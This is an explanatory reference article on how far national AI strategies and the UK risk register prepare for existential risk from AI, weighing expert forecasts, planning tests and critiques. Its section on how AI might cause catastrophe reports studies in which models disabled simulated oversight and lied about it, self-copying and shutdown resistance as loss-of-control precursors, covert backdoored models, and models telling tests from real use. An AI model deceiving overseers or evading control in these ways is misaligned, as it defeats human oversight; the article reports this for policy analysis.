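# Existential risk preparedness in national AI strategies

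## What would count as planning for existential risk from AI?

Existential risk preparedness is the work a government does in advance to prevent, detect, contain and survive a disaster that could end humanity or permanently remove its control over its future. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are familiar candidates. Some researchers, AI company leaders and officials now add advanced artificial intelligence, a worry that goes back to Alan Turing and other founders of computing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the main international review of the science, and experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations gave guidance on it. It reports deep disagreement among experts. Some think AI could lead to human extinction, while others expect that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will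 catch dangerous behaviour in time.

### Existential and catastrophic risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, such as mass deaths or national collapse, from which humanity could recover. The Black Death was catastrophic but not existential, because the survivors rebuilt. It killed as many as 200 million people, the equivalent of four billion today, according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), though that figure is at the high end of historians' estimates.

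Existential catastrophes differ from other catastrophes in being permanent, and the number of deaths is a poor guide to permanence. Hendrycks and colleagues count a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which nobody has to die. AI systems come to run a booming economy for purposes unrelated to people, who live no worse than they do today but can no longer change the economy's direction.

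The difference matters for planning because after a catastrophe a government can hold an inquiry, rewrite its plans and do better next time, as the United Kingdom has tried to do since COVID-19. It could not do this after an existential catastrophe, so all the useful work has to come before the catastrophe or in its earliest stages.

Laws set their own thresholds, mostly below existential risk. The US Code defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction only, which leaves out a permanent loss of control that people survive. Its term "global catastrophic risk" covers events that could significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide. The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk". *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) lists the Act's examples, which range from the spread of discriminatory content to AI models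 that copy themselves. Researchers set thresholds too. The expert study behind MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* counted a harm as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. A government can therefore do everything a law on "catastrophic" or "systemic" AI risk requires without considering extinction.

### How AI might lead there

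Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. In the severe cases that Bengio and colleagues consider, regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Three conditions would all have to hold. The system would need abilities that let it escape control, such as deceiving its overseers, carrying out long plans and copying itself to other computers. It would need a tendency to use those abilities that way. And people would have to deploy it somewhere it could do damage, with access to cloud computing or a power grid, for instance. The harmful tendency can arise without malice, because AI models learn from examples and feedback and can learn the wrong lesson. In one experiment, an agent always found a coin in the same place during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another, models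 ordered to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. On evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet bring about a full loss of control, but agents have become considerably more capable since.

AI could also help people who set out to do mass harm. Few people have the knowledge and laboratory skill to make a pathogen, and Hendrycks and colleagues reason that the chance of an engineered pandemic grows with the number who do. AI systems can supply some of that skill. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports a recent expert consensus that improving models are lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse. Novices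 still have to get equipment and materials, and how much AI adds to the overall danger remains uncertain. For cyberattacks, the evidence comes from real cases. One AI developer reported in November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort of an intrusion. Most attacks of either kind, even catastrophic ones, would leave survivors to rebuild. Hendrycks and colleagues think an engineered pathogen could do worse, since its makers could design it to be deadlier and to spread more easily than any natural one. It is harder to see how a cyberattack alone would end humanity, though an AI system already out of control could use the same skills to stop people from shutting it down.

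A third possibility is that a small group uses AI to seize power permanently. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues observe that even the worst societies in history depended on human participation, which gave people some influence and brought those systems down when they failed to meet basic needs. A group whose AI systems did its policing, fighting and administration would not have that dependence. Someone could also seize power covertly by tampering with a model during development so that it secretly serves them. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but nobody has established that the method would work in practice, and some experts expect ordinary security measures to prevent it. A seizure of power is existential only if the new rulers can make it permanent, which few past regimes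 have come close to doing.

The last route is gradual and needs no attacker. Kulveit and colleagues point out that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because they cannot function without them. Pay for labour makes up about 60% of US economic output, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI does the work more cheaply, firms that keep humans in charge lose out to firms that do not, and wages stop being the main way people get a share of what the economy produces. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to respond to its citizens. Companies that profit from AI labour can spend the money on shaping law and public opinion, which makes the loss of human influence harder to stop. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind, which assume that AI progress continues without interruption. Bengio and colleagues call it highly speculative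 that small losses of personal autonomy could add up to society-wide effects.

Planners would call this last route a chronic risk, one that builds slowly and that governments leave to ordinary policy. An attack, a coup or an AI system escaping its developers' control would be an acute risk, a distinct event that calls for an emergency response. A government would therefore need more than one kind of document to plan for both.

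### Where a plan could appear

The obvious place to look for such planning is a national AI strategy, a government's published statement of its aims and planned actions on AI. A ministry for technology or the economy usually writes it. Its promises are not legally binding, though a minister who drops one may face criticism.

A national risk register is an official list of the emergencies a country prepares for, usually ranked by likelihood and impact. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of an internal assessment, written for emergency planners, including businesses and charities. By listing a risk, the government commits itself to the judgement that the risk is serious, but the measures for dealing with it are in other documents. The Cabinet Office, the central department for British emergency planning, refers readers of an earlier edition to separate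 strategies on subjects such as biological security and cyber security.

An emergency plan goes further and specifies who does what once the disaster has begun. The UK government (2026) distinguishes such a plan from its pandemic preparedness strategy, which it says is "not, however, a plan for responding to a pandemic". US law requires a federal plan for catastrophic incidents to cover certain measures, including alerts to the public in periods of elevated threat and efforts to secure supplies of basic necessities.

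Statutes create only the duties and powers they specify. Some require a government to study a problem. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to give Congress an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk every ten years. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) carried out such an assessment at the research organisation RAND, covering AI, asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Other statutes require planning. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires the main local emergency responders to maintain plans. Others give officials powers, for example to control the spread of disease. A duty to assess AI risk every ten years does not give anyone the power to order a data centre to shut down.

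Finally, classified plans can be the most specific of all, and they commit the officials who have clearance to read them. Nobody outside that group can check whether the plans exist or hold the government to them.

### Six tests

These documents commit governments to such different things that searching them for the word "existential" is not enough. The six tests below are this reference's own, and no government or standards body has adopted them. They apply to everything a government has published and done about the risk, since no single document is likely to satisfy them all.

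1. Named: does an official document state that AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control?
2. Assessed: has the government worked out how this might happen, how likely it is and how bad it would be?
3. Assigned: does a particular minister, department or agency own the risk and answer for it?
4. Backed by legal powers: can the owner compel others to act, such as an AI company that does not want to?
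5. Funded: is there money for the work?
6. Rehearsed: have the people who would take the decisions practised taking them?

An AI strategy that warns of existential risk in its introduction and then turns to skills and data centres passes the first test but fails the other five. Naming a risk takes only a sentence, while each later test requires somebody to give something up. A department that accepts ownership also accepts the blame for failures. Legal powers take up parliamentary time and provoke opposition from those they would bind, and money for preparedness comes out of some other budget.

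The order is not strict, since a general emergency law may give ministers usable powers over a danger that no document mentions. Plans for catastrophic AI risk also deserve some credit, because a pandemic that will kill millions and one that could kill everyone look much the same in their first week.

British pandemic planning has all six. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) lists a pandemic of an unknown "disease X" as the first of its spotlight risks. The government's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2025) assesses acute health threats over the next five years and gives each a "reasonable worst-case scenario". The Department of Health and Social Care owns the risk. Once a pandemic becomes a whole-of-government emergency, a taskforce under the Cabinet Office takes over coordination.

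Legal powers come from the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984 and the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, and the health department is drafting an "All Pandemic Hazards Bill", due by March 2027, for Parliament to pass quickly when needed. Funding is around £1 billion for health protection over the current spending period. In autumn 2025, every government department, the devolved governments and local emergency planners rehearsed their response to a simulated pathogen over several weeks in Exercise Pegasus. The UK government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* calls it the largest pandemic exercise in the country's history. Ministers told Parliament in *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025) that a further phase, on recovery, would follow in 2026.

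The tests measure whether planning exists. Its quality is harder to judge, and a country can pass the tests without being ready. Before COVID-19, Britain had a 2011 strategy for pandemic influenza and a draft bill to go with it. The bill gave ministers a starting point for the Coronavirus Act 2020, but by the UK government's own account it lacked some of the powers they turned out to need. Exercise Pegasus also exposed confusion about who takes which decisions, particularly at local level. Britain could find these faults because it had a draft bill to use and an exercise to run, whereas a government that has only named a risk has no plans to test.

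### What public documents leave out

Some country may well have a secret plan for losing control of an AI system, and public documents would not show it. The assessment behind the British risk register is internal and classified, as the BCI, a professional body for business continuity managers, notes in *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025). Even for pandemics, on which the British government publishes a great deal, the document that defines roles and decision-making in central government is for internal use. The lack of a published assessment is therefore weak evidence that a government has done nothing. A missing legal power is much stronger evidence, because powers over private companies generally need a published law, at least in a democracy. A large rehearsal that involves companies and local responders is also hard to keep secret.

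The other limit is that a growth strategy may omit the risk even though another office is working on it. In Britain the Cabinet Office reports on national emergencies and long-term threats in documents such as *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), while the department for science and technology is responsible for AI policy. In a country organised like this, a reader could miss most of the emergency planning by reading only the AI strategy, or the AI safety research by reading only the risk register. Concluding that a government has no plan requires checking both documents, as well as its statutes, budgets and record of exercises.

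## Is the risk serious enough for governments to plan for?

Whether governments should plan for an existential catastrophe from AI depends on how likely it is, how much is at stake and what preparing would cost. Experts' estimates of the likelihood differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The case for some planning is still fairly strong, because even the low estimates are high for a disaster of this size and many of the measures would help in other emergencies. The case for expensive or coercive measures is weaker and depends far more on which estimates are right.

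### What experts estimate

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent figures. The study surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025, using the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds and can revise their own. Experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. MIT's threshold for catastrophe comes from this study and is set at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, though damage to democracy or privacy on a comparable scale could also meet it. The experts answered once assuming that governments and companies would add no new AI safeguards, and once assuming that they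 would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

The table gives the average probability of catastrophe by 2030 for the risks closest to human survival and control.

| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or self-copying | 21.5% | 12% |
| Use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
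| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Racing between developers or states | about 17% | 7% |

The experts estimated that, without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With safeguards, five risks stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%.

The survey's numbers are probably inflated, because people who worry about AI are more likely to volunteer and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than good general forecasters do, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. The survey's threshold for harm is also low for assessing existential risk. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage, and no question separated extinction or permanent loss of control from a loss of that size. The study is therefore more useful as evidence that experts expect very large harms, and expect ordinary precautions to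 reduce them considerably, than as evidence about existential risk.

Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as a risk of uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity, and they give no probability for it. In February 2026 they judged that the sustained autonomous operation needed for loss of control was not yet feasible. By August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) was citing early signs that highly autonomous, goal-directed systems are "an imminent concern". Autonomy is only one of the conditions for losing control, but researchers expected to have more time to study it.

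The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate prediction). The institute set a much higher threshold for harm, asking how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, now over 800 million people, within a five-year period. The answers depended heavily on the pace of AI progress. If AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, the median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI in 2030 matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%.

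In 2025, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, found by AI agents (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026). This suggests that progress has been faster than the panel expected, so the figures for rapid progress deserve more weight. However, one early success does not refute a forecast of 60% by 2040, and success in mathematics is weak evidence about physical tasks.

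Older surveys did ask about extinction. In a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median respondent put about a 5% chance on human-level AI having an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, almost all participants answered such questions, so the figure does not come from an alarmed minority who chose to answer them.

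According to Rose Hadshar and the organisers, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who made forecasts and then had an incentive to change one another's minds. Its best-known estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI this century is roughly 3%, and the superforecasters were less worried than the experts. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute chose 22 people because they disagreed. The concerned participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%.

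### Stakes and costs

Even the sceptics' estimate of a 0.12% chance of catastrophe would amount to about ten million expected deaths among people alive today if the catastrophe were extinction. That is more than the total that countries have reported from COVID-19, and it excludes everyone who would otherwise have been born later. *Big bang, low bar* argues more generally that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

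Multiplying a tiny probability by enormous stakes can justify preparing for almost anything, since any imagined catastrophe has some chance of happening. The case for preparing for AI risk is stronger than most because researchers can already observe parts of the mechanism, such as models that disable simulated oversight, and because some of the people building the technology share the worry. Still, the size of the stakes shows only that a government should do something, not which measures would work.

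Cost matters more for that choice. Assigning an owner, checking which legal powers already exist and running an exercise take little more than staff time. Other measures are expensive but useful whatever happens with AI. Better defences against an engineered pathogen also protect against a natural one, as the RAND researcher Jackson (2026) points out in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. But Jackson concedes that keeping manual controls for a power grid alongside automated ones is expensive, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask their experts which safeguards would work or what they would cost.

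### Forecasts without frequencies

None of these estimates is based on counts of past events, as an insurer's estimate of house fires is. Superforecasters earned their reputation "over short time horizons", according to the Forecasting Research Institute, and nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) makes a related criticism of two warnings from that year, *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both depend on AI rapidly improving itself, becoming superintelligent and turning out to have lethal goals. Because all three steps have to happen, confidence in the conclusion should be lower than confidence in the least certain step.

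That is a good argument against near-certainty of doom, but a weaker one against planning, which needs only a modest probability. An engineered pandemic or a permanent seizure of power would not require AI to improve itself first. Governments also cannot wait to measure how often existential catastrophes occur, because one can happen at most once.

Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed. They can partly avoid this dilemma by monitoring warning signs that researchers can already measure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* suggests tracking precursors of loss of control, including whether systems copy themselves without help or resist shutdown. A government could decide in advance how to respond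 if the results worsened. However, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a reassuring test result is weaker evidence of safety than it once was.

Smaller AI disasters will provide some data on how often such events happen. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Governments would learn from such events how well emergency services cope, but much less about the odds of the largest catastrophes, just as data on car crashes are of little help in estimating the odds of nuclear war.

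### Distraction from present harms

Many critics object less to estimates of the risk than to the attention it gets. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already causing harm. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords also warned against letting exaggerated apocalyptic fears distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophe. The article adds that the fear mostly reflects the priorities of wealthy countries, while misinformation and other immediate harms may matter more in poorer ones.

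In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and the rest in Britain. Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants in the first experiment were then asked what harm AI was capable of causing, those in the second how likely that harm was and how serious it would be, and those in the third all three questions.

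Headlines about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which participants in every group considered more likely. The one possible exception was in the second experiment, where readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it did not appear in the larger third experiment.

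The public can apparently worry about both existential risk and present harms. For governments, though, the distraction objection is about staffing, because a ministry with six AI specialists cannot assign all six to both subjects at once. The experiments don't settle that objection, since they recorded people's opinions just after reading five headlines, not how governments allocate resources. The conflict is somewhat reduced because officials who can investigate a discriminatory AI system have some of the skills needed to investigate a dangerous one.

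### Abuse of power, foreign rivals and large companies

A government with emergency powers to shut down data centres or seize AI models could use those powers to silence opponents or favour a friendly company. This risk deserves more attention than people who worry about extinction usually give it, because a permanent seizure of power is itself a route to existential catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert puts the chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will slide into authoritarianism by 2040 at roughly 25% if AI progress is rapid. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) accuse advocates of existential-risk policy of preferring centralised, expert-led control to democratic debate. The temptation to do so is real, but their evidence is thin because they analyse only one manifesto for each of three camps.

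A frightened government will use whatever law it has, so refusing to plan does not remove the danger. In June 2026 the US government used an export-control directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The panel's median expert gives a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU will restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Legislators can attach limits to an emergency power if they write it before the emergency. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act, for example, ministers' emergency regulations lapse after at most 30 days. Such limits protect people only while courts and parliaments can enforce them, so the objection is still a good reason to keep the powers narrow.

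Others fear that caution hands the lead to a rival. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* is one of the texts Oldenburg and Papyshev analyse, treats regulation as an enemy of progress, and supporters of this view often add that a rival country will not wait. Jackson replies that caution can help a country compete. The first country to build advanced AI starts receiving its benefits sooner, but also starts suffering losses from accidents, misuse and unrest. Over time the advantage goes to the country with the most benefit left after subtracting those losses. In Jackson's illustration, a runner-up with 5% lower losses eventually overtakes the country that got the technology first.

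How soon the runner-up catches up depends on how large the costs are. Suppose AI brings each country benefits worth 100 a year, and the winner has a five-year head start. If the winner loses 90 a year to AI-related damage, it nets 10 while the runner-up nets 14.5, and the runner-up catches up about 16 years after the winner began. If the winner loses only 50 a year, catching up takes 105 years. The argument is therefore persuasive if AI does nearly as much damage as good, but weak if AI mostly goes well. It also assumes that the winner cannot turn its lead into a lasting monopoly.

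Jackson's reply works best for measures that do not slow development, such as backup communications for emergency services. It offers little to a government considering a pause in training. A developer that holds back alone bears the full disadvantage, while everyone shares the benefit, and Saeri and colleagues see the same problem between countries. The fear of falling behind is a serious obstacle to restrictions such as a pause unless rivals accept them too.

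One complaint is that safety rules entrench large companies, because testing, documentation and audits have fixed costs that a large company can absorb and a start-up may not. This matters less at the frontier, because building a leading system from scratch already costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. A law can also exempt developers below a certain size. The conflict between safety and competition is harder to avoid for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They help researchers and firms with fewer resources, but nobody can recall them, and users can remove their safeguards more easily. A rule that requires developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model would in effect ban open-weight releases, which would benefit companies that sell access to closed models.

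### AI as a "normal technology"

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, sets out the most developed alternative to planning for superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet did, but over decades, because organisations take a long time to change how they work, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They think people will have time to notice problems and to keep control of AI in the ways they keep control of other machines. AI's recent feats in mathematics do not settle the matter, since the argument concerns how fast people adopt AI as well as how clever it is.

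Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should build resilience, the ability to absorb shocks and recover from them. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Restricting powerful models to a few licensed companies, for instance, would concentrate power and leave everyone else with weaker defences.

Jackson gives similar advice but bases it on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents". In systems with many tightly connected parts, failures interact in ways that no designer foresaw and spread before anyone understands them. Jackson expects AI agents to cause such accidents regularly, and compares the remedy to firebreaks. Companies can cap how many actions an agent may take in an hour. Data-centre operators can develop ways to isolate one customer's misbehaving system without switching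 off the whole building. Local emergency managers can find out beforehand whether they have the authority to cut a data centre's power. Jackson criticises national AI strategies for treating risk management only as a duty and not as a source of advantage.

Someone who fears extinction could accept nearly all of this. Both camps have reason to want reports of AI incidents, protection for whistleblowers, technical experts inside government, early-warning systems, and stronger cyber and biological defences. They already work together to some extent. Kapoor co-wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Narayanan was a senior adviser.

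The two sides disagree about measures that would help in one future and do harm in the other. Narayanan and Kapoor favour competition and open models, so that many defenders have good tools. But if a single uncontrolled system could be fatal, spreading the ability to build one is reckless. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that thinks superintelligence is likely to kill everyone, wants an international halt or strict limits on development and an "off switch" to use if needed. On the view that AI is a normal technology, these measures would sacrifice large benefits and give governments dangerous powers to prevent something that will probably not happen.

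Resilience is also limited because it assumes that somebody is left to recover, as its advocates mostly acknowledge. Jackson deliberately sets extinction aside to concentrate on the many futures between abundance and ruin, and says this is no argument against prevention. Backup power and trained responders would help contain an AI system that is fast but clumsy, but they would do little against one that could outthink the responders, and almost nothing about a slow loss of human influence over the economy.

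A government that cannot tell which camp is right can start with the measures both accept and prepare some of the disputed ones without putting them into force. Britain's draft pandemic bill is a model for this kind of preparation. A draft law on stopping a dangerous AI system would cost little and restrict nobody until it passed, but it would be useful only if the warning came early enough for legislators to vote on it.

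## Why do national risk assessments tend to leave it out?

Governments usually decide which emergencies to prepare for by ranking them, so they are unlikely to plan for a danger missing from the ranking. Roger Hargreaves, then head of the Cabinet Office unit for emergency planning, told the inquiry behind the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) that Britain's risk assessment was "the starting point for all our preparedness activity". The public version of that assessment has no entry for human extinction or loss of control from AI. Low probability only partly explains these omissions. Officials look only a few years ahead and want evidence, which is hard to find for a danger without precedent. They also class AI as a chronic risk, which removes it from the ranking.

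### How a risk gets onto the British register

The full National Security Risk Assessment is classified, but the government publishes its method in the National Risk Register. Individual departments start by identifying risks in their own fields. The environment department, for example, puts forward environmental risks. A risk that spans several departments, as an uncontrolled AI system might, can easily end up with no department putting it forward.

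The department then writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario". The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) defines this as the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely variations. The House of Lords committee called it a subjective judgement, somewhere between the worst possible outcome and the most likely one. In the current pandemic scenario, up to half the population falls ill. Officials using this definition would probably exclude a pathogen engineered to kill nearly everyone.

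For accidents and natural hazards, officials next use data, models and expert judgement to estimate the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in five years. For attacks, they estimate the likelihood over two years by weighing the attackers' intent and capability against the vulnerability of the targets. They then place the estimate in one of five bands: under 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% or over 25%.

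British officials score impact in seven areas, including human welfare, essential services and the economy, and combine the results into a single number from 1 to 5. Any scenario with more than 1,000 deaths gets the top score for fatalities, so the death of everyone in Britain would score 5, the same as an accident that kills 1,001 people. The upper limit of each band is about five times that of the one below, and if the scale continued at that rate, the death of everyone in Britain would score 11. The assessment also focuses on harm within Britain, so billions of deaths abroad would add little.

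Officials plot each risk on a grid of likelihood against impact, and outside experts challenge the scores. In 2026 the UK government rated a pandemic as catastrophic, with a 5–25% chance within five years. The department that assesses a risk is also responsible for managing it, and the department's secretary of state is responsible for the plans. When a House of Lords committee reported in 2021, the Cabinet Office's emergency planners had no power to audit those plans formally.

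### Is the risk too unlikely to qualify?

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) says that the British assessment excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. The two-year limit is partly out of date, because the paper's sources for it are from 2018 and 2021. In 2023 the Cabinet Office extended the period to five years for non-malicious risks and kept it at two years for malicious ones, and both periods still apply in 2026. The published likelihood scale has no minimum, since its lowest band covers everything under 0.2%, though the classified assessment may still use one.

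An AI system pursuing its own goals is neither an ordinary accident nor an attack by a malign actor. In an October 2025 speech quoted by the House of Lords Library, Ken McCallum, the head of the security service MI5, warned that autonomous AI systems might one day evade human control, and that AI "may never 'mean' us harm" but could still cause it. Officials would look five years ahead if they treated loss of control as an accident, but two years ahead when assessing a terrorist who used AI to make a pathogen.

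Forecasts of extinction usually cover a much longer period than the register, so comparing the two means converting the forecasts to yearly risks. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median expert put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. If the yearly risk *r* stays constant for the 77 years from 2023 to 2100, then (1 − *r*)^77 = 1 − *P*, where *P* is the total probability. A total of 3% is about 1 in 2,500 a year and a total of 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000, both well above 1 in 100,000.

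The yearly risk is unlikely to be constant, though assuming so is convenient. If AI systems cannot yet escape control but may be able to later, most of the danger lies in the later years. The table shows what happens if the yearly risk grows by 5% a year, and what happens if the experts' whole 3% falls within the first ten years.

| Forecast to 2100 | Timing | Yearly chance at the start | Chance in the first five years | Register's band |
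|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | Constant | 1 in 20,000 | 0.025% | Under 0.2% |
| 0.38% | Growing 5% a year | 1 in 220,000 | 0.0025% | Under 0.2% |
| 3% | Constant | 1 in 2,500 | Just under 0.2% | Under 0.2% |
| 3% | Growing 5% a year | 1 in 27,000 | 0.02% | Under 0.2% |
| 3% | All in the first ten years | 1 in 330 | 1.5% | 1–5% |

Only the superforecasters' estimate with growing risk starts below 1 in 100,000, and it would rise above that level in about 2039. Depending on the timing, the same 3% can mean a five-year chance of 0.02% or 1.5%. Most of these figures fall in the lowest likelihood band, but that does not disqualify a risk from the register. The 2025 register included a civil nuclear accident, which it put in the lowest band for likelihood and the highest for impact.

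Officials could list loss of control over AI as a risk without taking a view on whether AI might kill everyone. An AI system that escaped its developers' control and caused more than 1,000 deaths in Britain would get the top score for fatalities.

### The short horizon

The five-year limit is a bigger obstacle than the size of the forecasts. If the danger is fifteen years away, officials who look five years ahead will find almost nothing to score, even though new laws and institutions may take much of that time to build. Hargreaves defended the two-year period then in force by arguing that officials can describe a risk in more detail and with less uncertainty over a short period. That is true, but an uncertain risk may still be large. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser at the time, told the same inquiry that a two-year outlook gives "the wrong answer".

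Parliament has also used a short horizon for AI. In early 2024 a House of Lords committee said existential risk from AI had a "non-zero likelihood", but not within three years, a period that ends in early 2027. In *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, the Lords debate on that report, one peer found this little comfort to "those of us who hope to live longer than three years".

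A short horizon suits dangers that change slowly, because officials will see them coming at the next review, but it works badly for a danger that can go from remote to likely between reviews. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute called this speed of change the "velocity" of a risk and told the House of Lords inquiry that ignoring it was a significant blind spot. The government has since begun reassessing risks more often, which should help with AI if someone puts it forward for scoring.

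### The demand for evidence

A department that submitted a likelihood estimate for an AI catastrophe would have no past cases to cite and would have to defend its number to experts who disagree widely. The House of Lords Library notes that uncertainty about the nature, timing and likelihood of loss of control makes the risk hard for policymakers to address.

Still, the register already includes events that have never happened. It lists a nuclear strike by miscalculation between other countries, and its pandemic entry covers a pathogen that nobody has identified. Officials also do not need a count of past events to assess malicious risks. They combine an attacker's intent, capability and access to vulnerable targets, which closely resemble Bengio and colleagues' three conditions for loss of control. Researchers already test AI models for harmful tendencies and dangerous abilities. A department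 could apply much the same method to loss of control. The estimate would be rough, but so are existing estimates for terrorism. The House of Lords committee found that likelihood estimates could be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, particularly for malicious risks.

### What follows from the chronic label

The UK government has kept chronic risks out of its main assessment since its 2020 register. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, first published in July 2025, covers them separately and describes 26 long-term problems, such as climate change, skills shortages and the "use and capability" of AI. The government does not give these risks a reasonable worst case, a likelihood band or a place on the grid, because it considers probability-based scoring less effective for systemic and enduring problems. That is sensible for skills shortages, which do not happen on a particular day.

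The four-page AI entry covers biased decisions, lost jobs, fraud, disinformation, cyberattacks, a possible arms race and the use of AI to design bioweapons. It does not mention loss of control or extinction, and it names no department as owner. It lists the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, as an example mitigation, but the UK government cautions that such examples may not represent current policy. The government also advises organisations holding workshops on these risks to avoid "overly utopian or dystopian perspectives", though it tells them not to initially reject any idea as too improbable.

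AI does enter the main assessment indirectly, because departments must show how chronic risks, including AI, could make their acute risks worse. The UK government gives the example of cyberattacks, which AI can automate and make easier to launch. The 2026 register added seven risks: interference in democracy, disruption to the criminal justice system, accidental damage to the gas network, a digital resilience failure, disruption to data infrastructure, and cyberattacks on data infrastructure and on water systems. Defence Online (2026) reports that the changes reflect how AI is making cyberattacks more sophisticated and more common. None of the new entries has an AI system as the source of the emergency.

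The chronic label suits a gradual loss of human influence, but not a model that copies itself to rented computers over a weekend. For an acute risk, the register also outlines what the country would need to respond. Mengesha and colleagues show that even one scenario in which an AI escapes would force a government to settle who would notice the escape, which agency would take charge, and what legal powers it would need to make a cloud company shut the system down. They add that, because of the chronic label, Britain's only current route to preparing for an acute AI emergency is a separate review of the government's capabilities.

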